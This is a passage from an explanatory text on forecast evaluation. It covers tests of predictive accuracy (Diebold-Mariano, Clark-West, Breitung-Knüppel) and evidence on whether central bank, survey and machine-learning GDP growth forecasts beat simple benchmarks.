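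The corrected test is still common. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies it to machine-learning and Phillips curve forecasts, and to each model's errors with real-time and with revised data. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian inflation and unemployment, tests four newer methods against whichever of two traditional models had the lower RMSE at each horizon. Choosing the benchmark after seeing the results biases this comparison slightly against the newer methods.

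### Overlapping horizons

Forecasts for more than one quarter ahead have overlapping errors. If quarterly shocks are uncorrelated and have equal weight, the errors of forecasts of growth over the next four quarters have autocorrelations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three quarters. For two equally accurate forecasts with such errors, the differences in squared errors have autocorrelations of about 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06. Their long-run variance is then 1 + 2(0.56 + 0.25 + 0.06) ≈ 2.75 times their ordinary variance, so 100 quarters carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

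The autocovariances in V are hard to estimate. If the six differences above came from forecasts three quarters ahead, V would be 0.20 − 0.11 − 0.21 = −0.12, and DM would require the square root of a negative number. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens often in samples of realistic size. A common remedy is to give longer lags less weight, in a way that keeps V from becoming negative.

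The test can also reject equal accuracy when it holds. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, simulated forecasts of equal expected accuracy with strongly autocorrelated errors. With 120 quarters, a test that ignored the autocorrelation rejected equality 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. One of their remedies includes more lags, with declining weights, and raises the critical value to allow for the uncertainty in V. Their formula gives a 5% critical value of 2.21 for 120 quarters and 2.41 for 40.

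The table gives test statistics comparing the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the no-change benchmark for US output growth. Positive values favour the survey.

| Period | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2016 | 4.47 | 2.64 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 2.24 | 2.21 |
| 1987–1996 | 3.92 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 1.68 | 2.01 | 2.41 |
| 1997–2006 | 2.28 | 3.01 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 1.87 | 2.41 |
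| 2007–2016 | 2.19 | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 2.41 |

The no-change forecast is an easy benchmark for quarterly growth, but even over 30 years of data the survey is not significantly more accurate two or three quarters ahead. In the last decade, it is not significantly more accurate at any horizon at the 5% level. Coroneo and Iacone note that the financial crisis may have improved the survey's relative accuracy while also making the differences in accuracy more volatile, so that significance is harder to establish. The survey may therefore have been better than the no-change forecast even where the tests find no significant difference.

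For the unemployment rate in 2007–2016, the classical statistic for the current quarter is 2.83, while the corrected one is 1.81. The classical formula assumes that one-step differences in squared errors have no autocorrelation. Here their autocorrelation was 0.67, and the no-change errors were also strongly autocorrelated.

Autocorrelation can also make a large advantage hard to detect. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), Coroneo and Iacone simulated a benchmark that ignores a persistent predictor. With 50 observations, one version of the test detected the better forecast 82% of the time when the predictor had no autocorrelation, but only 8.5% of the time when its autocorrelation was 0.8. At that autocorrelation, the test rejected equality more often, 11.8% of the time, when the forecasts were equally accurate. Power fell partly because the design held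 the difference in MSE fixed while both MSEs grew, which raised the true relative MSE from 0.50 to 0.74.

Their example with real data is euro area inflation in 2010–2020. Two quarters ahead, an autoregression had an MSE of 0.35 and a constant forecast of 2% had an MSE of 1.42, giving a relative RMSE of 0.50. Despite gaps like this at short horizons, they report that the test failed to reject equal accuracy. Inflation stayed below 2% for years, so the constant forecast's errors were highly persistent. A poor benchmark can be harder to beat by a statistically significant margin than a good one. The problem is more serious for year-on-year growth, inflation and unemployment than for quarterly GDP growth, which has much less autocorrelation.

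### When the larger model contains the benchmark

Researchers often add a predictor to a simple model and compare the two models' forecasts. The larger model nests the smaller one, meaning it becomes the smaller one when some of its coefficients are zero. An autoregression with an added index of economic activity nests the plain autoregression, and almost any model with a constant nests the mean forecast.

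If the added predictors are useless, their true coefficients are zero and the two models are equally good in population. But the forecaster doesn't know this and has to estimate the coefficients. With k useless coefficients estimated from R quarters, the extra error adds roughly k/R to the relative MSE:

expected relative MSE ≈ 1 + k/R

With four coefficients and 80 quarters, the expected ratio is 1.05 if the predictors have no value. A ratio of 1.00 would therefore be mildly encouraging, although most readers would take it as a sign that the predictors had failed.

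The usual critical values are also wrong for nested models. Under the null that the larger model's extra predictors are useless, the two forecasts would be identical if the coefficients were known, so any observed difference in squared errors comes from estimation error. Clark and McCracken (2005) show in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts* that the Diebold-Mariano statistic then does not generally have a normal distribution. At longer horizons, its distribution also depends on the properties of the data. In their simulations, bootstrap critical values, computed from artificial data in which the extra predictors are useless, worked reasonably well.

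Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a simpler solution, which removes the estimation noise from the comparison. Let f₁ and f₂ be the forecasts of the small and large models, and e₁ and e₂ their errors. Since e₂ = e₁ + (f₁ − f₂), squaring and averaging gives

MSE₂ = MSE₁ + 2 × average of e₁(f₁ − f₂) + average of (f₁ − f₂)²

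If the added predictors are useless, nothing in the large model helps to predict e₁, so the middle term should be close to zero. The last term cannot be negative, and it is the amount by which the large model's MSE should exceed the small model's. Clark and West subtract it from MSE₂ before comparing:

adjusted difference = MSE₁ − (MSE₂ − average of (f₁ − f₂)²) = 2 × average of e₁(f₂ − f₁)

This is positive if the large model tends to depart from the benchmark in the right direction, even if it departs too far. The next table shows the calculation for four invented quarters, in percent.

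| Quarter | Outcome | f₁ | f₂ | e₁² | e₂² | (f₁ − f₂)² | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 9 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | | | | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The large model has a relative MSE of 1.40, but the adjusted difference is 1.5 in its favour. The test statistic is the average of the last column divided by its standard error, and here it is about 0.5. The test is one-sided, because only a positive difference is evidence that the predictors help. Clark and West recommend the ordinary critical values of 1.28 for the 10% level and 1.64 for the 5% level. The statistic is not exactly normal, but tables of its simulated distribution suggest that a nominal 10% test of one-step forecasts rejects a true null between 5% and 10% of the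 time.

In their own simulations, the adjusted test's median rejection rate under a true null was about 8%, while the unadjusted test's was below 1%. In a design modelled on US GDP growth, with 40 forecasts to evaluate and models first fitted to 80 quarters, the unadjusted test detected useful predictors 58% of the time and the adjusted test 97%. But for forecasts a year ahead with the same small sample, the adjusted test rejected a true null about 15% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

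### Useful predictors and accurate forecasts

Clark and West also forecast actual US GDP growth one quarter ahead, making 80 forecasts for 1985–2004. The small model was an autoregression on one past value, and the large model added four lags of the Chicago Fed's index of economic activity. Both used the latest 67 quarters for estimation.

The MSE was 3.89 for the autoregression and 3.93 for the larger model, so the relative MSE was 1.01, and the t-statistic was −0.09. Subtracting the average squared difference between the forecasts, 1.09, gives the larger model an adjusted MSE of 2.84 and raises the t-statistic to 2.07. The index therefore contained information about growth, even though the forecasts that used it were no more accurate.

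The 2.84 is not an MSE that any forecaster achieved, and dividing it by 3.89 would not give a meaningful relative MSE. A better illustration of the index's value is the average of the two forecasts, which has an MSE of

(3.89 + 3.93)/2 − 1.09/4 = 3.64

This is 6% below the autoregression's MSE. The larger model's forecasts differed from the autoregression's in the right direction but by too much, and averaging the two sets of forecasts halves the difference.

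The Clark-West test suits a researcher who wants to know whether an indicator belongs in the dataset. An official choosing between two published forecasts needs to know which is more accurate, including the errors from badly estimated coefficients, so the unadjusted difference in MSE is the right measure. If the models are always estimated on a fixed number of past quarters, the estimation error never fades and is part of the forecasting method. Giacomini and White showed in 2006 that the Diebold-Mariano test can then compare the methods, even when the models are nested. Its null hypothesis is that the methods are equally accurate with estimation error included, which differs from the hypothesis that the extra predictors are useless.

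Sometimes a researcher can't tell in advance whether two models coincide in population. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, handle this case by adding a random disturbance to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic, so no preliminary test is needed.

### Testing the variance ratio

Breitung and Knüppel developed tests for the variance ratio, where the benchmark is the mean of the evaluation sample. Their null hypothesis is that the forecasts are uninformative:

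expected squared error ≥ variance of the target

An uninformative forecaster should expect a sample ratio slightly above one, because the sample mean fits the evaluation quarters better than any other constant, even the true mean. If growth has variance σ² and no autocorrelation, the expected sample variance over 50 quarters is σ²(1 − 1/50) = 0.98σ². A forecaster who estimates the mean from 100 earlier quarters has an expected MSE of σ²(1 + 1/100) = 1.01σ², so the ratio is about 1.01/0.98 = 1.03. Also estimating a slope whose true value is zero adds about 0.01. In Breitung and Knüppel's simulation of a series without autocorrelation, uninformative forecasts of this kind had an average ratio of 1.04.

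The classical Diebold-Mariano test ignores this handicap and requires a ratio well below one. Their modified statistic is

n × (MSE − sample variance) / ω²

where ω² is the long-run variance of the target. For uninformative forecasts with negligible estimation error, it has the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, which is below 0.0039 only 5% of the time. The forecasts count as informative if the statistic is below that value. With 50 quarters and no autocorrelation, this means a variance ratio below 1.0001, so in practice almost any ratio below one is enough.

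Their second test regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks whether the slope is significantly above zero, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. It looks for a positive slope because, by the general expression for the MSE given earlier, movement in the forecasts can reduce the MSE only through a positive covariance with the outcomes. This is again a test of information rather than accuracy, since a forecast with a slope of 0.3 is informative but, as shown earlier, less accurate than the mean.

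The next table gives simulation results for autoregressive forecasts initially fitted to 100 observations and evaluated over 50. The first two series resemble changes in US inflation, and the third resembles US GDP growth from 1996 to 2016, with an autocorrelation of 0.42. The last two columns show how often each test classified the forecasts as informative.

| Series and horizon | Truly informative? | Average variance ratio | Modified test | Regression test |
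|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation changes A, 1 quarter | Yes | 0.96 | 71% | 61% |
| Inflation changes A, 2 quarters | No | 1.03 | 13% | 4% |
| Inflation changes B, 2 quarters | Yes | 1.00 | 40% | 19% |
| GDP growth, 1 quarter | Yes | 0.88 | 84% | 88% |
| GDP growth, 2 quarters | Yes | 1.03 | 28% | 20% |
| GDP growth, 3 quarters | Yes | 1.06 | 10% | 6% |

For the first row, the classical test detected the information only 12% of the time. The modified test was far more sensitive, but its false alarm rate exceeded the intended 5%, at 13% in the second row and up to 19% for another series. Small chance movements in the forecasts can push the ratio just below one, and the critical value leaves almost no margin for this. The regression test was more reliable, with a false alarm rate at or below about 5%.

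The GDP rows show how easily a small gain in forecast accuracy is lost. With known coefficients, the ratio two quarters ahead would be 1 − 0.42⁴ = 0.97, but estimation error and the advantage of the sample mean raise the average to 1.03. Doubling the evaluation sample to 100 quarters increases the modified test's detection rate only from 28% to 40%.

By Breitung and Knüppel's approximate guide, both tests detect informative forecasts at least 93% of the time if estimation error is negligible and the sample size times the true R² is at least 10. R² here is one minus the variance ratio. With 80 quarters, this requires an R² of at least 12.5%, or a relative RMSE against the mean of about 0.94 or lower.

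### How far ahead were the Consensus forecasts informative?

Breitung and Knüppel applied both tests to quarterly forecasts that Consensus Economics collected from professional forecasters between 1996 and 2016. They averaged across forecasters in each of the G7 countries and the euro area and used the second published figures as outcomes. Most samples had 79 quarters, but the euro area's had 48. Starting with the current quarter, they tested one horizon after another until a test detected no information. The limit in the table is the last horizon before that, in quarters ahead.

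| Target and test | US | Euro area | Japan | Germany | UK | Italy | Canada | France | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, modified test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| GDP growth, regression test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Inflation, modified test | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Inflation, regression test | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

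For quarterly GDP growth in Italy, the limit is one quarter by the modified test and five by the regression test. Breitung and Knüppel suggest that bias may explain such gaps, since it raises the MSE without changing the forecasts' correlation with the outcomes. The gap between the median limits was wider for consumption growth, at 0.5 and 3 quarters respectively.

The limit for inflation is longer because the figures are year-on-year, not because forecasters have greater foresight. With year-on-year figures, a fill-in forecast like the one described earlier should beat the mean up to two quarters beyond the current one. With some data for the current quarter, it should do so up to three quarters beyond, which matches the median limit. In Japan, the limit rose to at least six quarters when the sample included increases in the sales tax, because the government had announced them well in advance.

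Breitung and Knüppel note that the estimated horizon may be too short if the forecasts are only weakly informative or there are few of them to evaluate. In the simulated GDP series, where every horizon was informative, both tests usually stopped after one quarter. They also note that the results apply only to the forecasts tested, because a method that uses more information might be informative further ahead. In the version published in 2021, they add tests against a mean calculated only from past data and still conclude that the Consensus forecasts for their main macroeconomic series are barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

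## How well do forecasts of GDP growth do against simple benchmarks?

Published forecasts of GDP growth have usually beaten simple benchmarks for the current quarter or year, but they have rarely beaten a forecast of average growth a year or more ahead. The near-term gains can be smaller than they look, because forecasters often already know growth for part of the period they are forecasting.

### The Reserve Bank of Australia

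Tulip and Wallace evaluated the Reserve Bank of Australia's forecasts from 1993, when the bank began to target inflation, to 2011. In the table, the first year ends three quarters after the forecast date, and the second ends seven quarters after it. Growth and inflation are four-quarter changes, and underlying inflation reduces the influence of extreme price movements. Each pair of RMSEs lists the bank's first and the benchmark's second, in percentage points.

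| Target | Benchmark | First-year RMSEs | Ratio | Second-year RMSEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Historical mean | 1.44 and 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.39 and 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Consumer price inflation | No-change | 0.89 and 1.90 | 0.47 | 1.27 and 2.19 | 0.58 |
| Consumer price inflation | 2.5% target | 0.89 and 1.41 | 0.63 | 1.27 and 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Underlying inflation | No-change | 0.54 and 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 and 1.08 | 0.74 |
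| Underlying inflation | 2.5% target | 0.54 and 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 and 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment rate | No-change | 0.62 and 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.97 and 0.89 | 1.10 |

For GDP growth in the first year, the bank's MSE was about 28% higher than that of a forecaster who always predicted the historical mean. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.23), so the bank may not have been truly worse, but there is no evidence that it was better. Using revised data would not have helped the bank, because later revisions tended to move early GDP figures towards the historical mean but not towards the bank's forecasts.

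The same forecasts would have looked skilful against a no-change benchmark. If growth is uncorrelated from one year to the next, the no-change forecast has an RMSE of √2 × 1.28 = 1.81 points, and the bank's ratio would have been about 0.80.

The inflation forecasts did contain information. The 0.47 is so low partly because the no-change forecast was much less accurate than the 2.5% target, and partly because the bank had included the goods and services tax of 2000 in its forecasts from early 1999. But the bank's RMSE in the first year was still 37% lower than the target's. For underlying inflation, which the tax barely affected, it was 28% lower, although this advantage shrinks and loses statistical significance when Tulip and Wallace measure outcomes with the most recent data.

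Tulip and Wallace consider three possible reasons why the bank could predict inflation but not growth. The first is that inflation and growth are unrelated, which they reject because evidence from many countries contradicts it. The second is that GDP growth is a poor measure of inflationary pressure, either because it partly reflects changes in supply or because inflation depends on the gap between output and its potential, not on growth. In that case, the bank could have judged the level of activity well enough to forecast inflation while failing to forecast growth. The third is that influences other than demand drove inflation. Tulip and Wallace do not choose between the second and third.

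### Against private forecasters

The bank's growth forecasts were also less accurate than the average forecast in Consensus Economics' survey of private forecasters. Over 1994–2011, the bank's RMSE three quarters ahead was 1.37 points and the Consensus RMSE was 1.24, a ratio of 1.11. At other horizons beyond the current quarter, the ratio was between 1.10 and 1.14.

The ratio of 1.11 is statistically significant (p = 0.02), although the slightly larger ratio of 1.13 against the historical mean is not. This is probably because the bank and the private forecasters made very similar errors. A small gap is easier to distinguish from chance when errors are highly correlated, as in the table of critical ratios in the last section. Tulip and Wallace describe the gap of 0.13 points as close to rounding error in economic terms.

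Two things might explain why Consensus forecasts of GDP growth were more accurate than the bank's. One is that, in the last few years of the sample, the bank published its forecasts before the latest GDP figures came out, while Consensus surveyed its panel after them. But for horizons beyond a year, even Consensus forecasts from the previous quarter beat the bank's by similar margins. The other is that the bank usually assumed unchanged interest rates, while private forecasters could predict changes. Removing the estimated effect of this assumption lowers the bank's RMSE by 5%, which would reduce the ratio of its RMSE to Consensus's to about 1.05, no longer significantly different from 1. This adjustment favors the bank, since it uses information from after the forecasts were made and makes no similar correction for Consensus.

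Private forecasters did not need much skill to beat the bank. The Consensus error of 1.24 points is close to the historical mean's 1.28 over a slightly longer sample, so the private forecasters were probably about as accurate as a constant forecast. Only 22% of the bank's forecasts for growth over the next four quarters were within half a point of the outcome. A half-point disagreement between two forecasters is therefore much smaller than the error either is likely to make.

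### How much of the year was already known?

The bank beat the historical mean at shorter horizons. But four-quarter growth to the current quarter includes three quarters whose figures the statistical agency has usually already published. The last column below gives the expected score of the fill-in forecaster described earlier, who adds up growth in the published quarters and assumes average growth in the rest. The calculation assumes that quarterly growth has no autocorrelation.

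| Quarters after the forecast | Bank's RMSE | Historical mean's RMSE | Ratio | Fill-in forecast against mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.40 | 1.51 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The bank's ratios at the first four horizons are all higher than those of a forecaster with no insight into the missing quarters. Revisions to the published quarters and the bank's earlier publication date after 2008 account for some of the gap. The ratio of 0.92 at eight quarters comes from a small, recent set of forecasts and is not significant (p = 0.12).

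Tulip and Wallace remove the effect of the known quarters by looking at growth in single quarters. The RMSE is then almost the same at every horizon, so the bank forecast growth in the current quarter about as accurately as growth two years later.

US forecasts have a similar pattern. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) averages the RMSEs of several forecasters, including the Federal Reserve's policymakers and staff, the Congressional Budget Office, and the Blue Chip and Philadelphia Fed surveys. The target is growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, which had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points over 1996–2015. The table divides the average RMSEs by that standard deviation and adds two calculated benchmarks for the current year: the fill-in forecast, and an autoregression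 with known coefficients and an autocorrelation of 0.42, the value that Breitung and Knüppel used to imitate US growth in almost the same period.

| Forecast made in | Current-year RMSE | Ratio | Fill-in forecast | Autoregression | Next-year RMSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.62 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 2.13 | 1.18 |
| Second quarter | 1.40 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
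| Third quarter | 1.26 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.96 | 1.09 |
| Fourth quarter | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 0.97 |

By the fourth quarter, a fill-in forecaster could expect almost the same ratio as the forecasters' 0.49, so that ratio is weak evidence of foresight. The best evidence is in the first row, where the forecasters beat both calculated benchmarks with the whole year still ahead. The benchmarks have an unfair advantage in the lower rows because they are calculated as if published figures never change. The real forecasters had only early estimates for the quarters treated as known, and Reifschneider and Tulip scored their forecasts against figures from April 2016.

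For the following year, the ratio is above one except for forecasts made in the fourth quarter. The sample mean is a demanding benchmark because nobody knew it in advance. A real-time estimate of the mean that was 1 point too high would have had an RMSE of √(1.8² + 1²) = 2.06 points, about the same as the forecasters had. Their forecasts for the following year may have been no worse than a constant forecast that could have been made at the time, but there is no evidence here that they were much better. For growth two and three years ahead, the average RMSEs were between 2.0 and 2.2 points.

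The Federal Reserve's staff had the lowest current-year RMSE in every quarter, including 0.79 points in the fourth. Reifschneider and Tulip think this may reflect timing, since the staff usually finished its fourth-quarter forecast in mid-December, with most of the quarter's data available. For the next year, the staff's RMSEs ranged from 1.75 to 2.20 points and were no better than the other forecasters'. Correlations between the forecasters' errors ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. In almost 90% of comparisons across growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates, a test found no significant difference between forecasters.

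### Nowcasts of quarterly growth

Forecasts of growth in a single quarter include no quarters with already published data, so they test what forecasters know more directly. The next table gives Stark's results for the Survey of Professional Forecasters' predictions of quarterly US GDP growth, at an annual rate, over 1985–2007. The outcomes are first releases except in the last column, which uses the figures available in 2010.

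| Quarters ahead | Survey's RMSE | Against no-change | Against autoregression | p-value | Against autoregression, 2010 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.02 |

The survey beats the no-change forecast by 22% to 32% at every horizon, but most of that advantage disappears against an autoregression. Only the nowcast, in the first row, is significantly more accurate than the autoregression, and its advantage falls from 19% against first releases to 9% against the 2010 figures, where it is no longer significant (p = 0.17). Forecasters predicted the first releases better than the later figures, perhaps because the statistical agency's early estimates rely on many of the same monthly indicators that forecasters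 watch.

Nowcasts made later can do better because more monthly data are available. But most of the gain in the US models that Siliverstovs re-examined came from recessions.

Doelp (2023), in *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, tested whether the survey does better against a simple benchmark when its panelists disagree more. The benchmark is a first-order autoregression fitted to the latest 60 quarters, and the sample is 1985–2017. Across nine US series, four horizons and four data releases, 56 of 144 tests found that the survey's relative accuracy depended on disagreement, and in nearly all of these it improved as disagreement rose. Real GDP was among the series with the fewest such results, so the tests give little support to the idea that growth forecasters are most useful in recessions, when disagreement about growth jumps. Nominal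 GDP, which combines real growth and inflation, had many such results, which Doelp attributes to the inflation part.

### A year or more ahead in Europe and the G7

The European Central Bank (ECB) has run its own Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1999. *An Evaluation of the Growth and Unemployment Forecasts* (Bowles, Friz and colleagues) found that the survey's forecasts for 1999–2008 were slightly better than naive and purely backward-looking benchmarks, but that their errors were highly persistent. *Twenty years of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters* (de Vincent-Humphreys, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2019) cites this study and a later one as evidence that the survey provides useful information about the economy. But a slight gain over a no-change forecast would be a weak result, because a constant forecast can beat that benchmark by a wide margin.

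Profumo (2018) was more sceptical. *The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area* compares forecasts of year-on-year growth one, two and five years ahead with a no-change forecast and two autoregressions, all using only data available at the time. It reports test statistics, not ratios. Measured by squared errors, the 35 surveys from 2002 to 2010 were not significantly more accurate than any of the three benchmarks at the 5% level.

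This result is weaker evidence against the survey than it seems. One-year-ahead forecasts from 35 quarterly surveys cover fewer than nine separate years, and their errors overlap. Both autoregressions, fitted to at most 30 quarters, also became unreliable from 2008 to 2010, with errors for GDP growth so large that the plot for one year ahead has a scale from −10 to 25 percentage points. A few very large errors make a benchmark's MSE very high but also very uncertain, so a test may fail to detect even a large advantage over the benchmark.

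In a separate sample of 20 surveys from 2008 to 2012, the survey forecasts did better, particularly against the no-change forecast and one of the autoregressions. Profumo suggests that forecasters had improved or gained from relying more on judgement after the crisis. A simpler possibility is that the recession and recovery made the benchmarks less accurate, as in the other crisis samples discussed earlier.

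In *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues found that the survey overpredicted growth on average and had a record similar to that of the euro area's central banks. They attribute most of the error to temporary rather than persistent misses. The panel's long-term growth forecast fell from 2.7% in 2001 to about 1.3%, so a constant growth forecast that looked reasonable in 2001 would have been a poor benchmark two decades later.

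Earlier work on other institutions is mostly discouraging. According to Tulip and Wallace, Vogel (2007) found low or negative skill scores for OECD and Consensus forecasts of growth in the G7 countries, as did Campbell (2007) for the US survey. Tulip (2009) reported similar results for the Federal Reserve's staff. Goodhart (2004) found worse results for the Bank of England, where growth tended to be lower when the bank had forecast it to be higher. Newer evidence is only slightly more favourable. The IMF's spring forecasts for the following year were no better than the historical average in the median advanced economy, and Breitung and Knüppel found Consensus forecasts barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

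### Recent forecasts and new methods

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Annual Forecast Review* (2025) compares a single year's forecasts with the outcomes. In November 2024, the bank forecast GDP growth of 2.3% over the year to June 2025, but actual growth was 1.8%. This 0.5-point miss was smaller than the bank's median absolute error of 0.8 points for one-year-ahead forecasts since 1990, but larger than the median market economist's miss. The bank describes its miss as relatively modest, but that is weak evidence of skill without a comparison to the error of a constant forecast over the same years.

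The review also acknowledges that the bank's growth forecasts had been too high over the past decade. One reason was that the bank assumed productivity growth would return to its higher historical rate. Forecasting with a long historical average relies on much the same assumption, so the bank could have matched or beaten that benchmark and still done worse than a constant forecast based on recent growth.

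In 2025, Croushore examined whether anyone could have improved the growth forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Earlier studies, looking back over the whole sample, had found that the panelists neglected information about monetary policy, such as the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Croushore found it difficult to produce better forecasts using only the data that forecasters had at the time.

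Machine-learning models have not clearly done better than other forecasts against simple benchmarks. Against a no-change forecast, the Canadian newspaper models did about as well as a constant forecast would be expected to do. In 2007–19, Goulet Coulombe's LGB+ beat an autoregression only when forecasting one quarter ahead, and by slightly less than the US survey did.

Some results for pretrained time-series models look better. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues compared several of them with no-change forecasts and with ARIMA, a standard family of models that use a series' own past. They report that the errors of both benchmarks rose on most measures, while the pretrained models were generally more resilient, and they suggest that pretraining helps models adapt to new levels. TimeGPT-1 was an exception, as its errors for national GDP rose significantly. Being more resilient than a no-change forecast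 is weak evidence of skill, and it is unclear whether the gain would hold against a mean benchmark.

These models may also have been trained on the outcomes they were tested on. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. The study also repeats an earlier criticism that evaluators often compare new models with poorly tuned classical ones.

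Its solution is to test models on simulated series, which cannot have been in the training data. This can show how well a model recognises patterns, but not whether GDP growth contains any. Testing that requires forecasts of quarters that end after the model's training, and each year adds only four. Pooling many countries would provide more outcomes, although a shock such as a pandemic affects them all at once.

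### Is growth a year ahead unpredictable?

The records suggest that forecasters have some information about growth in the current quarter and little about growth more than a year ahead. Reifschneider and Tulip give several reasons why different forecasters fail in the same way. Forecasters all use the past as a guide, economists' understanding is limited, and no shock repeats an earlier one exactly. Some disturbances may also be impossible to foresee by any method. We cannot tell from the forecast errors how much each of these contributes.

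Good policy could be another reason, since it removes the deviations from target that a central bank can foresee. The results for Australian underlying inflation fit this explanation well. The bank's forecasts had a ratio of 0.72 against the target in the first year, when interest rate changes have had little time to affect inflation, and 1.03 in the second.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's forecasts of GDP growth were no better than the historical mean even in the first year, and quarterly growth was almost as hard to predict in the current quarter as two years ahead. Monetary policy is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak forecasts for the current quarter, because a change in interest rates cannot offset a shock within the same quarter. Short-lived shocks and errors in measuring GDP are more plausible reasons. Tulip and Wallace note that surprises in growth have little momentum.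 If they had more, they would accumulate, and forecast errors would increase with the horizon.

Policy can also stabilise the economy without keeping growth stable. If a recession leaves output 2% below potential and policy closes the gap over two years, growth should be about 1 point above average each year. A forecaster who understood the policy could predict this, so successful policy would make some movements in growth easier to forecast.

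Tulip and Wallace point out that the weak record of growth forecasts affects how much weight a central bank should give them, and whether the bank should respond to expected conditions or to those it can already observe. The Reserve Bank of Australia put less emphasis on forecasts than some other central banks did, and more on analysing the current state of the economy.
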